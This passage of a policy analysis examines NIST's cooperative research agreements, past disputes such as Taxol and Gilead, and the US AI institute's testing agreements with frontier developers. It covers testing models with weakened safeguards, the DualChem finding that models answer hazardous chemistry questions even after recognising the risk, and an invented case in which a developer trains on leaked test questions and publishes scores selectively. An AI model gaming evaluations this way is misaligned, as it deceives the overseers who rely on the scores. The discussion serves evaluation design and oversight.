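Collaborators don't bring NIST much money. NIST reported that they contributed $7.7 million under CRADAs in fiscal 2023 and $6.3 million in 2025. It earned even less from licences, just $66,596 in 2024. All the reporting agencies together earned about $95 million from licences in 2020, or about 15 cents for every $100 of the $64.6 billion the government committed to research at its laboratories that year. Congress wanted CRADAs to benefit the public through companies' products, so the low revenue doesn't mean they have failed, but those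 benefits are much harder to count.

NIST's average time to approve a CRADA fell from 109 days in 2020 to 61 days in 2024. The count starts when the memo proposing the award arrives, so it leaves out any earlier negotiations. One CRADA could cover several models, so an AI developer would not have to wait that long before every release.

### What researchers have found

In *The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research*, the economists Adams, Chiang and Jensen (2003) looked for the effects of CRADAs inside companies. They studied 220 industrial research laboratories that worked with federal ones and belonged to 115 companies making chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment or motor vehicles. They used research managers' views of how important each type of link with federal laboratories was to compare CRADAs and the other links with one another.

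In the working-paper version, Adams and colleagues called CRADAs the primary channel through which federal laboratories increase companies' patenting and research. Industrial laboratories with a CRADA obtained more patents and spent more on research, even though a company could have used the government's help as a reason to spend less of its own money.

But companies choose whether to sign a CRADA, and laboratories choose whom to sign with. Suppose a car maker decides to move into batteries. It hires chemists, doubles its battery budget and signs a CRADA with a federal laboratory that has good battery-testing equipment. Three years later it has more patents than its rivals. The CRADA may have helped, or both it and the patents may have resulted from the decision to move into batteries. Economists call this a *selection effect*. Companies that sign CRADAs already differ from those that don't,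 so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the agreement with the effects of whatever led companies to sign it.

All the companies in the study had some connection with federal laboratories, which makes the comparison fairer than one with companies that had never dealt with the government. But a company that negotiates a CRADA is probably still more committed to a project than one that only attends a laboratory's workshops. To separate the effect of the agreement from the effect of that commitment, researchers would need a group of companies that signed, or didn't, for reasons unrelated to their research plans.

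In *Privatizing R&D*, Jaffe and Lerner (1999) found that after the reforms of the 1980s the national laboratories gradually caught up with research universities in patents per dollar of research. Because a laboratory can produce more patents by patenting trivial ideas, they also counted how often later patents cited the laboratories' patents. By that measure, the quality of the laboratories' patents held steady or improved, while the quality of university patents fell. This is encouraging evidence for the reforms as a whole, but Congress changed several laws in that decade, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of CRADAs.

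Others have studied individual agreements closely. *Improving the effectiveness of public-private R&D collaboration* (Ham and Mowery, 1998) uses case studies at a nuclear weapons laboratory. *Technology-Transfer and Collaboration Between Industry and National Laboratories* (1997) covers five CRADAs at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, and discusses what helped and what got in the way. Case studies can reveal problems that a count of patents would not, such as a slow approval that stalled a project. But five agreements are too few to show how common a problem is, or what the companies would have done without the laboratory.

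The choice of cases can also bias the evidence. In 1994 the vice chairman of Congress's Joint Economic Committee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to review how well CRADAs transferred technology. GAO then agreed with his office to produce case studies that "highlight the benefits" of such collaborations (GAO 1994). These can show that CRADAs sometimes work, but not how often.

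This research has little bearing on AI testing because it measures patents and research spending, mostly in manufacturing. A safety test that leads a company to delay a dangerous product might produce neither. Four well-documented disputes are more useful because they show what happens when the interests of the laboratory, the company and the public diverge.

### Taxol and the public's share

Bristol-Myers Squibb developed the cancer drug Taxol with NIH through a CRADA signed in 1991. The drug's active ingredient, paclitaxel, originally came from the bark of the slow-growing Pacific yew, so doctors could not treat many patients until someone found a better way to make it. The agreement required the company to develop a manufacturing process but did not require it to pay NIH royalties.

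The drug reached the market in 1993 and by 2001 had become the best-selling cancer drug in history. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon asked Congress's auditors to examine the deal. The figures in GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2003) attracted wide press coverage, summarised in California Healthline's *NIH Received Few Royalties From Development of Taxol, GAO Report Finds*:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| NIH spending on Taxol research, 1977–2002 | $484 million |
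| Bristol-Myers Squibb's spending on development | About $1 billion |
| The company's sales of Taxol | $9 billion |
| Royalties paid to NIH | $35 million |

NIH therefore got back about seven cents in royalties for every dollar it spent. The company had agreed in 1996, three years after the launch, to pay a royalty of 0.5% of sales. At that rate, $35 million in royalties implies sales of about $7 billion, which is consistent with total sales if most of them came after 1996. A royalty ten times as high would have brought in $350 million on the same sales, still less than NIH spent.

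Ron Wyden's office used a lower figure of $183 million for the taxpayers' investment, probably because it covered a shorter period. The senator's main complaint was that NIH hadn't used its existing powers to get a better deal. It had neither negotiated an adequate return nor required evidence that the price was affordable. Taxpayers had also funded five of six clinical trials and the survey that discovered the drug, so they had shared the risk with the company.

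NIH reasonably replied that the auditors had failed to recognise all the public benefits of its research, according to The Scientist's *NIH censured for Taxol deal*. Patients got a drug that worked, and a company that had to spend $1 billion might not have gone ahead on much worse terms. GAO itself concluded that the partnership had produced results critical to Taxol's commercial use.

But NIH's bargaining position got worse with time. In 1991 the company needed NIH's research to bring a drug to market. By 1996 it was already selling the drug, and NIH had little left to withhold. A laboratory that wants something for the public, whether a royalty, a lower price or a published report, will find it easiest to get before it signs the agreement.

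### The pricing clause

NIH began asking companies for reasonable prices after a dispute over the price of AZT, the first approved treatment for AIDS. Government scientists had helped to test the drug, and many people thought that its maker, Burroughs Wellcome, charged far too much. After protests by activists and hearings in Congress, the company cut the price by 20% in 1989. NIH also added a condition to its standard CRADA, according to an account by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, requiring a "reasonable relationship" between a licensed product's price, the public's investment in it and the public's health needs.

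The clause did not define "reasonable". A company that signed a CRADA at the start of a project would have to spend most of the project's money, and might have to wait ten years for an approved drug, before learning whether NIH accepted the price. This uncertainty may have bothered companies as much as the prospect of lower prices.

NIH named Pfizer, Abbott, Merck and Upjohn among the companies that refused to enter new CRADAs because of the clause. In 1994 a panel of advisers reviewed the clause, along with NIH's rules on licence rights and fair access to CRADAs, and reported to the agency's director, Harold Varmus (NIH, 1994). Varmus dropped the clause in the spring of 1995, saying in NIH's announcement that it had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without giving the public an offsetting benefit.

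For years afterwards, opponents of price conditions could cite this episode as proof that such conditions don't work. KEI (2021), a nonprofit that campaigns for cheaper medicines, challenged the evidence. It noted that the number of CRADAs also depends on how much research NIH has to offer, and that NIH's average budget in 2006 and 2007 was 3.1 times what it had been while the clause applied. KEI calculated that NIH signed more standard CRADAs per dollar of its budget in the years with the clause than in the years without it.

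KEI's calculation weakens the claim that the clause made CRADAs collapse, but doesn't show that the clause was harmless. CRADAs were new in the late 1980s, and companies' interest might have grown faster without the clause. The budget is also a rough measure of what NIH had to offer, because most of the money goes to outside universities rather than NIH's own laboratories. And the total could have held up even if the companies that refused were the ones best able to bring a drug to market.

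Varmus's second point, about the lack of benefit, is harder to dismiss. According to Antiviral Agents Bulletin's *PHS/NIH Abandons "Reasonable Pricing" Licensing/CRADA Policy* (1995), the clause had been in essentially all such agreements since 1989. The Taxol agreement dates from 1991, so it presumably included the clause, yet Wyden still complained that NIH had never required evidence of a fair price. A vague condition that nobody enforces may be the worst choice, because companies have to plan for the possibility that the government will enforce it, while the public gets nothing unless it does.

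AI developers could refuse to sign too. With a condition such as a fixed date for publishing test results, a developer would at least know what it was agreeing to. Some developers might still refuse, but they could not cite uncertainty about what the government would demand later.

### Chip-making and foreign access

In March 1997 a group of American chip makers led by Intel signed a CRADA with three Energy Department laboratories: Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia. Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices were the other members. The group wanted to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print finer circuits on a chip.

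The lithography agreement was far larger than most CRADAs. The companies were to pay $250 million over three years to cover the full cost of the laboratories' work, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). That is about $83 million a year, or 13 times what all of NIST's CRADA partners contributed in fiscal 2025, even before adjusting for inflation. Other American companies could join if they paid at least $5 million.

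The members made chips, however, so other companies would have to turn the laboratories' results into chip-printing machines that worked in a factory. Some of the likely candidates were foreign. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a report by Schacht and McLoughlin for the Congressional Research Service, describes opposition from critics concerned about foreign suppliers' involvement.

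Both sides had a reasonable case. A chip maker wants the best machine it can buy and may not care much where the supplier is based. The country would gain something if Intel could use a foreign machine to make better chips in American factories. But American toolmakers could lose their business to competitors that had benefited from the expertise of American weapons laboratories, and the country might come to depend on a supplier it didn't control.

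All of the most advanced AI chips now depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, and part of the research behind it came from a CRADA. The first commercial electronics made with the technology went on sale in 2019 (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). Today the only supplier of the machines is ASML, a Dutch company. The CRADA was only one cause of this outcome, because a technology that takes 22 years to reach the market depends on many other decisions and investments.

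Evaluating these agreements early can also be misleading. Because of the long delay, anyone who had judged this one by the products on sale after five or even fifteen years would have called it a failure.

The dispute was about who would benefit from the work, and the laboratories could not settle it just by choosing American partners, because the companies had their own suppliers and customers and their interests only partly matched those of Congress. The same could be true of an AI developer that learns from a federal laboratory how to make its model safer. It may have data centres abroad, foreign investors and customers all over the world. It would be best to settle in the agreement, before the research starts, whether the developer is free to share what it learned with them.

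### Gilead and the missed notice

The dispute between the drug company Gilead and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arose under three material transfer agreements and two clinical trial agreements. None of these was a CRADA, but the promises at issue were much like those in one. Lettow examined the agreements in *Opinion and Order* in the Court of Federal Claims, where companies can sue the government for breach of contract.

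Starting in 2004, the CDC asked Gilead for free drugs for research on pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), in which people without HIV take medicine to avoid infection. Gilead provided the drugs under transfer agreements that required the government to tell the company promptly about any invention it discovered while using them, and to give the company an opportunity to license the invention, according to WilmerHale (2023), the law firm that represented Gilead.

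The government obtained patents on PrEP and offered Gilead a licence. Gilead refused and asked the patent office's review board to reconsider the patents. Two lawsuits followed, one over the patents and one over the agreements.

In the patent case, the government sought up to $691 million for sales of Truvada for PrEP and up to $311 million for a second drug, Descovy. Some advocates for people with HIV hoped royalties would pay for a national programme to make PrEP affordable for everyone. In May 2023 a Delaware jury found the government's patent claims invalid, according to POZ, a magazine about HIV. The government asked the judge to overturn the verdict and later appealed.

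Gilead did better with its own lawsuit, in which the Court of Federal Claims found that the CDC had broken the transfer agreements by failing to report the inventions promptly, and the trial agreements by applying for patents at all. By May 2024 the two sides were arguing about damages. Gilead was using its lawyers' bills to support its claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gilead Ordered to Show Attorney Bills in HIV Studies Breach Suit* (2024), so the government might have had to pay Gilead's legal costs. The parties eventually settled.

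It's hard to say exactly how much harm the missed notice did. The jury found the patents invalid, and a prompt letter from the CDC would not have made them valid. But the breach gave Gilead a claim for damages. It also affected the patent trial, where the judge let Gilead present evidence about the transfer agreements. The U.S. government (2024) challenged that decision on appeal, arguing that Gilead had known about the patents before it infringed them.

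An early notice might also have made the dispute cost less. Gilead could have taken a licence, or explained why it thought the invention wasn't new, before the two sides spent years arguing. Scientists who are busy with a study can easily forget a promise that a lawyer in another office negotiated. A laboratory can reduce that risk by making one person on each project responsible for sending the required notices and keeping copies.

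### Testing a partner's product

All four disputes were about who could sell products, at what price, and who owned the ideas behind them. None involved a laboratory publishing an unwelcome finding about its partner's product over the partner's objections, which is the situation that matters most for AI testing.

The two drug cases come closest to government testing of AI models, because government researchers were testing whether a company's drug worked. But the Food and Drug Administration, not NIH or the CDC, decided whether the company could sell it. The FDA requires its own evidence and can refuse approval, so it would have had a chance to notice if NIH's scientists had judged Bristol-Myers Squibb's drug too favorably.

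NIST has more experience of judging its partners than these cases suggest, because it also provides the routine services that inflate its CRADA statistics. In fiscal 2024 it performed 8,264 calibration tests and accredited 597 laboratories through a voluntary, fee-funded programme. A laboratory that applies for accreditation pays NIST to decide whether it is competent, and NIST has done this for years without having to regulate anyone.

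NIST's calibration work is a useful precedent for voluntary testing, but calibrating an instrument is easier than testing a new AI model. When NIST calibrates a thermometer, both sides already agree on what a correct reading is, and a bad result rarely embarrasses the customer in public. With a new model, the testers may have to work out what counts as a dangerous answer during the test, and the company may have billions of dollars that depend on the result.

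## What has the US AI institute signed with companies?

The AI institute at NIST has signed CRADAs with members of an industry consortium, with Scale AI and with a nonprofit called OpenMined. It has also signed agreements to test the models of five frontier developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST has called some of these testing agreements memoranda of understanding and the rest "agreements". Their text does not appear to be public, and NIST has not announced which law it signed them under. The testing agreements are probably not CRADAs, although much of the work could qualify for one.

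### The AI consortium

NIST invited organisations to join what was then the AI Safety Institute Consortium through a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal. Applicants sent a letter of interest, and NIST asked those it accepted to sign a consortium CRADA. NIST could offer a different agreement to organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA.

Under NIST's December 2023 template, members pay $1,000 a year and do the research in working groups. NIST opens membership to organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models, which are worth far more to it than the fee.

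The most important term for AI testing is clause 4.6, which leaves national-security tests of specific models to separate agreements. A developer that joined the consortium has signed a CRADA with NIST, but that CRADA does not cover those tests. A statement that a developer "has a CRADA with NIST" may therefore refer only to consortium membership.

NIST now wants the group, renamed the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, to work on investment and "economically beneficial adoption" as well as measurement and security. This moves the group's work further from testing dangerous capabilities.

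### Scale AI and DualChem

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale's research laboratory would develop tests together. Scale would then offer them to AI developers of any size, who could choose whether to share their results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale argued that this would save governments the cost of building their own testing operations.

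So the joint research consists of designing the tests, and the institute has no automatic right to see how a particular developer's model performed. A developer could keep a bad result private.

Scale originally suggested mathematics, reasoning and coding as subjects. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that came out 20 months later, is much more closely connected to national security. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts assembled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

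Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 frontier models. They generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67%, or roughly 400 of 600 questions. With that many questions, chance could move a model's score by about four percentage points in either direction. The benchmark can separate the best models from typical ones, but a two-point gap between models is weak evidence that one is better.

The results on the models' judgement are more worrying. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions and to answer low-risk, high-benefit ones more readily, but they found no such pattern. The models' ratings of a question's seriousness often differed from the experts', and even when a model identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that this surprised her most.

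Many of these questions have ordinary uses, such as Sehwag's example of how to synthesise a protein, so a high rate of answers is not alarming in itself. The lack of a link between a question's risk and whether models refuse it is better evidence that the safeguards are weak. Scale also wanted to study "uplift", the extra help a novice gets from a model, but accuracy measures that only indirectly. Measuring uplift directly would require comparing novices who have a model with novices who don't.

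Scale executive Max Fenkell said it was essential to keep the test data away from the models, because they learn the answers to widely distributed tests. A CRADA suits this need well, because unpublished test questions plausibly qualify for the five-year protection of joint results. The test will probably stop being useful before that protection ends.

### OpenMined and other partners

In *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, NIST (2026) announced on March 27 that the institute would work with OpenMined on testing AI when the model, the data or the questions must stay secret. OpenMined develops open-source software for secure computing between organisations. NIST expanded CRADA as "collaborative" rather than "cooperative" research and development agreement, so the same error in accounts of Scale's contract seems to have come from the institute itself.

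In an ordinary test, one side has to trust the other. NIST could leak a model that a developer gives it, and a developer could record questions that NIST sends to its servers and use them in training. So far, the institute and OpenMined have announced only a research project, which aims to make rigorous tests possible without that trust, using OpenMined's PySyft software and its successors. If it succeeds, a developer and the institute could see a score without seeing everything that went into it.

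NIST plans to use the research in voluntary standards, including ones for measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. ExecutiveGov reported that the institute also agreed in March to work on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency. The institute's CRADA partners include universities as well as Scale and OpenMined.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

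The US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive access to the company's major new models before and after release. The parties also planned joint research on measuring models' capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

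Both companies described the purpose as testing models before release. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the institute would help "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment", according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an agreement for "pre-release testing of our future models" and said it was important to do this at the national level, SC Media reported. Neither statement mentions a duty to delay the release of a model that tests badly.

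Testing followed, and in November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST (2025) reported in September that both companies had made concrete security improvements because of the American institute's research and evaluations, and had described them in blog posts. Anthropic also lists the institute among the outside organisations that have tested its models.

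These examples show that the agreements led to real work and that the parties could publish some of it. They are weaker evidence of how often the institute finds serious problems, because a company has little reason to write a blog post about a weakness it hasn't fixed.

NIST and the two companies later renegotiated the memoranda. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST said the changes reflected instructions from the Secretary of Commerce and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed.

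### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

On May 5, 2026, the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with three more developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail about the tests than the 2024 announcement did.

Developers "frequently" give the institute versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards may stop a model from answering a question about nerve agents that it could otherwise answer. Testing a version with weaker or no safeguards shows what a user could learn by getting round them, while testing the normal version shows whether its safeguards work.

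The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the institute's TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who study AI and national security. NIST said it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough for rapid changes in AI.

By that date the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models not yet released. If it did all of them after signing the first memoranda, it averaged about two a month. NIST did not announce how many came before release. That number would best show whether companies give the institute time to find problems while they can still fix them privately.

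In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft announced that it would work with NIST on better ways to provoke unexpected behaviour in AI models and find routes to misuse. The two would develop shared datasets and procedures to make such tests more systematic and easier to reproduce. Microsoft announced a separate agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute at the same time.

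President Trump also signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is about how the companies govern themselves and is separate from the institute's testing agreements.

### What is public

As of early December 2026, the text of the five developer agreements does not appear to be public, whether through FOIA, the companies or NIST. NIST did not name a statute in its 2024 or 2026 announcement.

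| Partner | Date | Name in public statements | Legal authority | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI consortium members | From 2023 | Consortium CRADA | Section 3710a | Original template available |
| Scale AI | February 2025 | CRADA | Section 3710a, if the name is right | Apparently not public |
| OpenMined | March 2026 | CRADA | Section 3710a, if the name is right | Apparently not public |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Memorandum of understanding | Not announced | Apparently not public |
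| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Agreement | Not announced | Apparently not public |

No law written specifically for the institute fills this gap. Tom's Hardware reported that when the institute signed the May 2026 agreements, it still lacked permanent legal standing, and the bills to grant it had not passed. The institute therefore has to rely on the powers of NIST and the Commerce Department.

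Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies for records about the testing framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, told the court that none of the four had produced any records by September 1. The White House had declined to disclose the framework's contents or legal basis, though it reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified.

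But Protect Democracy did not send a request to NIST or ask for the institute's agreements with developers, so it could win its case without those agreements becoming public.

The government has published the full text of at least one memorandum on AI testing, between the Department of Energy and the Commerce Department (Department of Energy, 2024). The two departments planned visits, exchanges of information and possible joint research, and left the national laboratories' part in the AI consortium to a separate agreement. Their memorandum is easier to publish than one with a developer because it contains no company's secrets. But a developer's memorandum presumably has some clauses that would reveal nothing about its model, such as the one that cites NIST's legal authority.

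A FOIA request to NIST might well produce those clauses, as David Besson's did for the Ligado CRADA. It would be even simpler to request the record of CRADAs that NIST has to keep. If the developers' names were missing from it, or appeared only as members of the consortium, that would be strong evidence that their testing agreements are not CRADAs.

### Are the developer agreements CRADAs?

NIST's wording suggests that the institute's agreements with frontier developers are not CRADAs. NIST put "CRADA" in the headline when the institute signed with OpenMined, but did not use the term in either announcement about the developers. Its March 2026 slides list the memoranda with frontier developers separately from the CRADAs.

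The announced terms also don't fit NIST's standard CRADA well. The standard agreement allows only NIST employees on NIST's side of the project team, but evaluators from across government can join these tests. This is weaker evidence, since NIST and a developer could have negotiated an exception.

NIST also tests companies' models through ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme run by its Information Technology Laboratory. Companies submit chatbots under NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement*, which cites NIST's general statute and its AI statute, not section 3710a. The company keeps the chatbot on its own servers and gives NIST the software and passwords needed to connect to it. NIST checks whether the chatbot works as claimed, tries to get past its safeguards and watches ordinary people use it.

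NIST may publish the anonymised conversations and its own analysis without giving the company time to review them before publication. It would be surprising for a developer with an unreleased model to agree to this. The companies in ARIA have less to lose, because they submit chatbots for tasks like planning meals and agree beforehand that the answers are not proprietary. The agreement shows that NIST can test a company's model without a CRADA, but the frontier developers have probably insisted on more secrecy.

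It remains unclear whether the institute has signed a CRADA with any company. NIST described the 2024 memoranda as a framework, so a company could have signed a CRADA for a particular piece of research within that framework. Congress also defined a CRADA as "any agreement" that meets certain conditions, so a developer could argue that its memorandum qualifies, whatever NIST calls it.

That argument has some force, but it would make too many agreements CRADAs. If every joint research agreement were automatically a CRADA, NIST would owe a licence option even to partners under its research collaboration agreements, which offer none. Congress also said it did not intend the CRADA provisions to limit an agency's other powers. The more natural reading is that NIST makes a CRADA when it chooses to use section 3710a.

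### Could an evaluation qualify?

NIST could choose to use that section for these tests only if they fit the definition. Most of the definition is easy to meet. NIST contributes evaluators, test methods and access to classified settings. The developer contributes access to its model, and Microsoft also contributes its own research. Nothing in the announcements suggests that NIST pays the companies. The work also fits NIST's mission under its AI statute.

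The phrase "specified research or development efforts" is difficult to apply to some model testing. Microsoft and NIST's work on new test methods easily counts. But if a developer sends the institute a slightly improved model, and the institute reruns the same questions and sends back a score, that looks more like a routine service.

Even the routine case has a loose precedent, since the Commerce Department counts NIST's calibrations as CRADAs. But that count comes from a statistical report, not a legal ruling, and the department may have grouped calibrations with joint research just for convenience.

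In the ARIA agreement, NIST classes its tests as "exploratory research" and rules out testing for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". The distinction depends on how NIST uses a test, so the same questions could be research in one project and oversight in another. NIST's stated aims for the developer agreements include voluntary product improvements, which fit research, and a clear government understanding of AI capabilities, which is closer to reporting. If officials began to use the scores to decide which models a company could release, the tests would be much harder to call research.

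The word "specified" could be a bigger obstacle than "research". A general promise of access to major new models probably would not qualify as a CRADA, because it does not name a piece of work. An agreement would probably qualify if NIST and the developer wrote a research plan listing the capabilities they wanted to study and the methods they would develop, then added each new model to the plan.

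### What depends on the answer

The legal basis matters most for findings that the institute's own staff produce. Without a CRADA's five-year protection, NIST would need another FOIA exemption to withhold them. Classified findings are separately exempt, and Exemption 4 would protect whatever the developer supplied, perhaps including the model's answers. NIST might also try the exemption for internal deliberations, but it fits a final score poorly.

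If the memoranda are not CRADAs, a developer may have less protection against disclosure of an embarrassing score than it thinks, and a journalist who requested the score would have a better chance of getting it. The memoranda's provision for sharing results confidentially would not make up for this, because an agency cannot create a FOIA exemption just by promising secrecy.

The developer's own secrets would be fairly safe either way, because Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act do not depend on a CRADA.

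A CRADA would also give the developer the usual option on an exclusive licence to any safeguard that the institute's staff helped to invent. Under the ARIA agreement, NIST keeps the rights to whatever its employees invent and gives the company no option. That is better for other AI developers, since NIST could let all of them use the safeguard.

The government would also lose something, because without a CRADA it would get a free licence to the company's own inventions only if NIST had negotiated one.

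## What would the standard terms do to a test of an unreleased AI model?

NIST's published forms show what would happen to a model test if a developer and the institute signed the standard terms as written. The example below is invented, and the real agreements may differ on every point. Outsiders may not be able to check for some time. The Trump administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy key documents even on its separate testing framework, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

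### The invented test

Suppose a developer called Tern plans to release a model on June 30, 2027. On April 1 it gives the institute access to two versions, the one it plans to sell and one with weaker safeguards. The institute wants to find out how much the model knows about chemical weapons and how reliably the safeguards keep that knowledge from users. The work involves seven items:

1. Tern provides the model and confidential documents that explain its safeguards.
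2. It also shares the results of its private tests, in which the safeguards failed on 2% of dangerous questions.
3. The institute uses 600 test questions. Its chemists wrote 400 of them in 2026 and the other 200 in April 2027, for this project.
4. By the institute's count, the safeguards of the version for sale fail on 54 of the 600 questions, or 9%.
5. The institute's staff work out why: the safeguards are unreliable for one type of question.
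6. Tern's engineers and the institute's staff devise a better filter together.
7. The institute writes a final report.

The table applies three sets of terms to these items. The first is NIST's two-party CRADA form from 2018, though the sample NIST posted in August 2026 may have changed some of those terms.

The second is a consortium CRADA, based on the original template for the AI consortium and the 2026 sample for the food-measurement group. It is the least realistic of the three, because the original AI template left national-security tests of specific models to separate agreements, and few developers would bring an unreleased model to a group that began with more than 280 organisations. NIST requires existing members of the AI consortium to sign an amendment, so its current terms differ in some respects from the original template.

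The third is a memorandum that covers only access to the model, together with NIST's non-disclosure agreement for receiving company secrets. A real memorandum could settle much more, but some settle very little. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is "voluntary, not legally binding", and its section on technical information lists things that the partnership "may include", without establishing who owns a test score.

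| Item | Two-party form (2018) | Consortium terms | Memorandum and non-disclosure agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and documents | Tern owns them. Only NIST staff see them. NIST needs consent to publish. | Tern owns them. NIST, its contractors and perhaps other members see them, so Tern should contribute nothing secret. | Tern owns them. Only named NIST employees see them. NIST needs consent to publish. |
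| Tern's private test results | As for the model. | Tern owns them and can keep them out of the joint work. | As for the model, if Tern marks them. |
| Test questions | NIST keeps the 400 old ones. Both sides get the 200 new ones, and either may publish those after a review. | Nobody claims US copyright in new ones. NIST publishes first. | NIST controls them, but Tern may use any that it sees. |
| Scores | Both sides have them. Either may publish after a review. NIST may withhold them for up to five years. | NIST publishes first, perhaps with a code in place of Tern's name. Tern may be able to block its own score. | NIST has them and need not share them. It may publish them without Tern's secrets. |
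| Weakness | Nobody owns a fact. Both sides know it, and either may publish it after a review. | Nobody owns it. NIST publishes first. | Nobody owns it. NIST may publish it without Tern's secrets. |
| Joint filter | Both own it. Tern can seek an exclusive licence to NIST's share. | Free for everyone to use. | Both own it if they can patent it. Tern has no licence option. |
| Final report | No US copyright in NIST's text. Tern gets 30 days to review it. | NIST publishes a joint report after members review it. | No US copyright in NIST's text. Tern has no right to review it. |

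Several of these entries contain hidden problems that the parties could fix before they sign. Changed terms go in Appendix B of the 2018 form.

### The questions can end up in the model's training data

NIST has to give Tern a copy of the 200 new questions, because they are CRADA data, but not of the 400 older ones, which are not. The form's confidentiality clause protects only what the company gives to NIST, so Tern would have no matching duty to keep NIST's questions secret within the company, and it could presumably train on the new ones.

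Suppose the safeguards fail on 9% of the questions in each set (18 of the 200 new ones and 36 of the 400 old ones). Tern trains the model on the new questions, and the institute tests it again. The failure rate falls to 1% (2 of 200) on the new questions but only to 7% (28 of 400) on the old ones. A tester who had only the new questions would conclude that Tern had nearly solved the problem.

Keeping the old questions out of the agreement may not be enough to protect them. If the model runs on Tern's servers, the institute has to send all 600 questions there, and Tern can record them. The model's answers also leak the questions, because they often repeat much of the question and are CRADA data even when the question is not.

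The solution is an amendment that excludes all test questions from the exchange, no matter when NIST wrote them, and forbids Tern to keep, study or train on any that reach its servers. The amendment should also let NIST remove anything from the answers that would reveal a question. Tern would still need examples to fix the problem, so NIST could set aside 50 questions for that purpose and never use them for scoring again.

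NIST already has some of the necessary wording. Under the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, the contract for NIST's chatbot-testing programme, a company may record the test conversations but may publish only its own system's answers. This keeps the questions from the public, though it doesn't expressly stop the company from training on them. An older CRADA between NIST, the University of Maryland and a third party has an exception for information that the "Receiving Party" developed independently. That wording suggests the duty of secrecy could apply to either side, which would be a useful precedent.

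NIST has a separate non-disclosure agreement for information that it gives to others. The recipient may use the information only for a stated purpose and may show it only to employees who need it. These limits expire after three years, so NIST would have to retire any test questions it had shared by then or negotiate a longer term.

The 2018 CRADA form replaces any earlier agreement on the same subject. If Tern signed the non-disclosure agreement in March and the CRADA in April, it could argue that the promise to protect NIST's questions had lapsed. NIST should sign the CRADA first, or state in Appendix B that the promise still applies.

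NIST could also write more of its questions for general use, before it has a particular company in mind. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Questions from such a programme would not be CRADA data, because NIST would not have first produced them in Tern's project. They would still need protection from Tern's server logs.

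Classification would be a stronger barrier. The 2018 form has a box to tick if the research concerns classified matters, and the rules on classified information override the form's other terms. Tern's engineers could then receive the test questions only with clearances. But the institute couldn't publish the questions either, and classifying a test just to keep it out of training data would be a misuse of the classification system.

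### Both sides can be selective with the scores

NIST's staff calculated the 9% failure rate, so it isn't Tern's proprietary information. NIST may still be able to withhold it under the rule on joint results in the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*, since companies rarely publish bad results about a product they haven't released. Under the 2018 form, Tern can ask NIST to keep the rate secret but can't require it to.

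That power covers what the laboratory releases and does not appear to stop Tern from publishing. After the usual 30-day review, Tern could report that its safeguards held on 546 of 600 questions and leave out the results for the version with weaker safeguards, which NIST might be withholding at Tern's request. Tern could still publish the figure under the ban on using NIST's name in advertising, though the ban would limit how Tern promoted it.

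NIST knows that Tern's private tests found a failure rate of 2%, less than a quarter of NIST's own figure. Readers would want to know why the two differ, but the 2% figure is proprietary, so NIST can't publish it without written consent.

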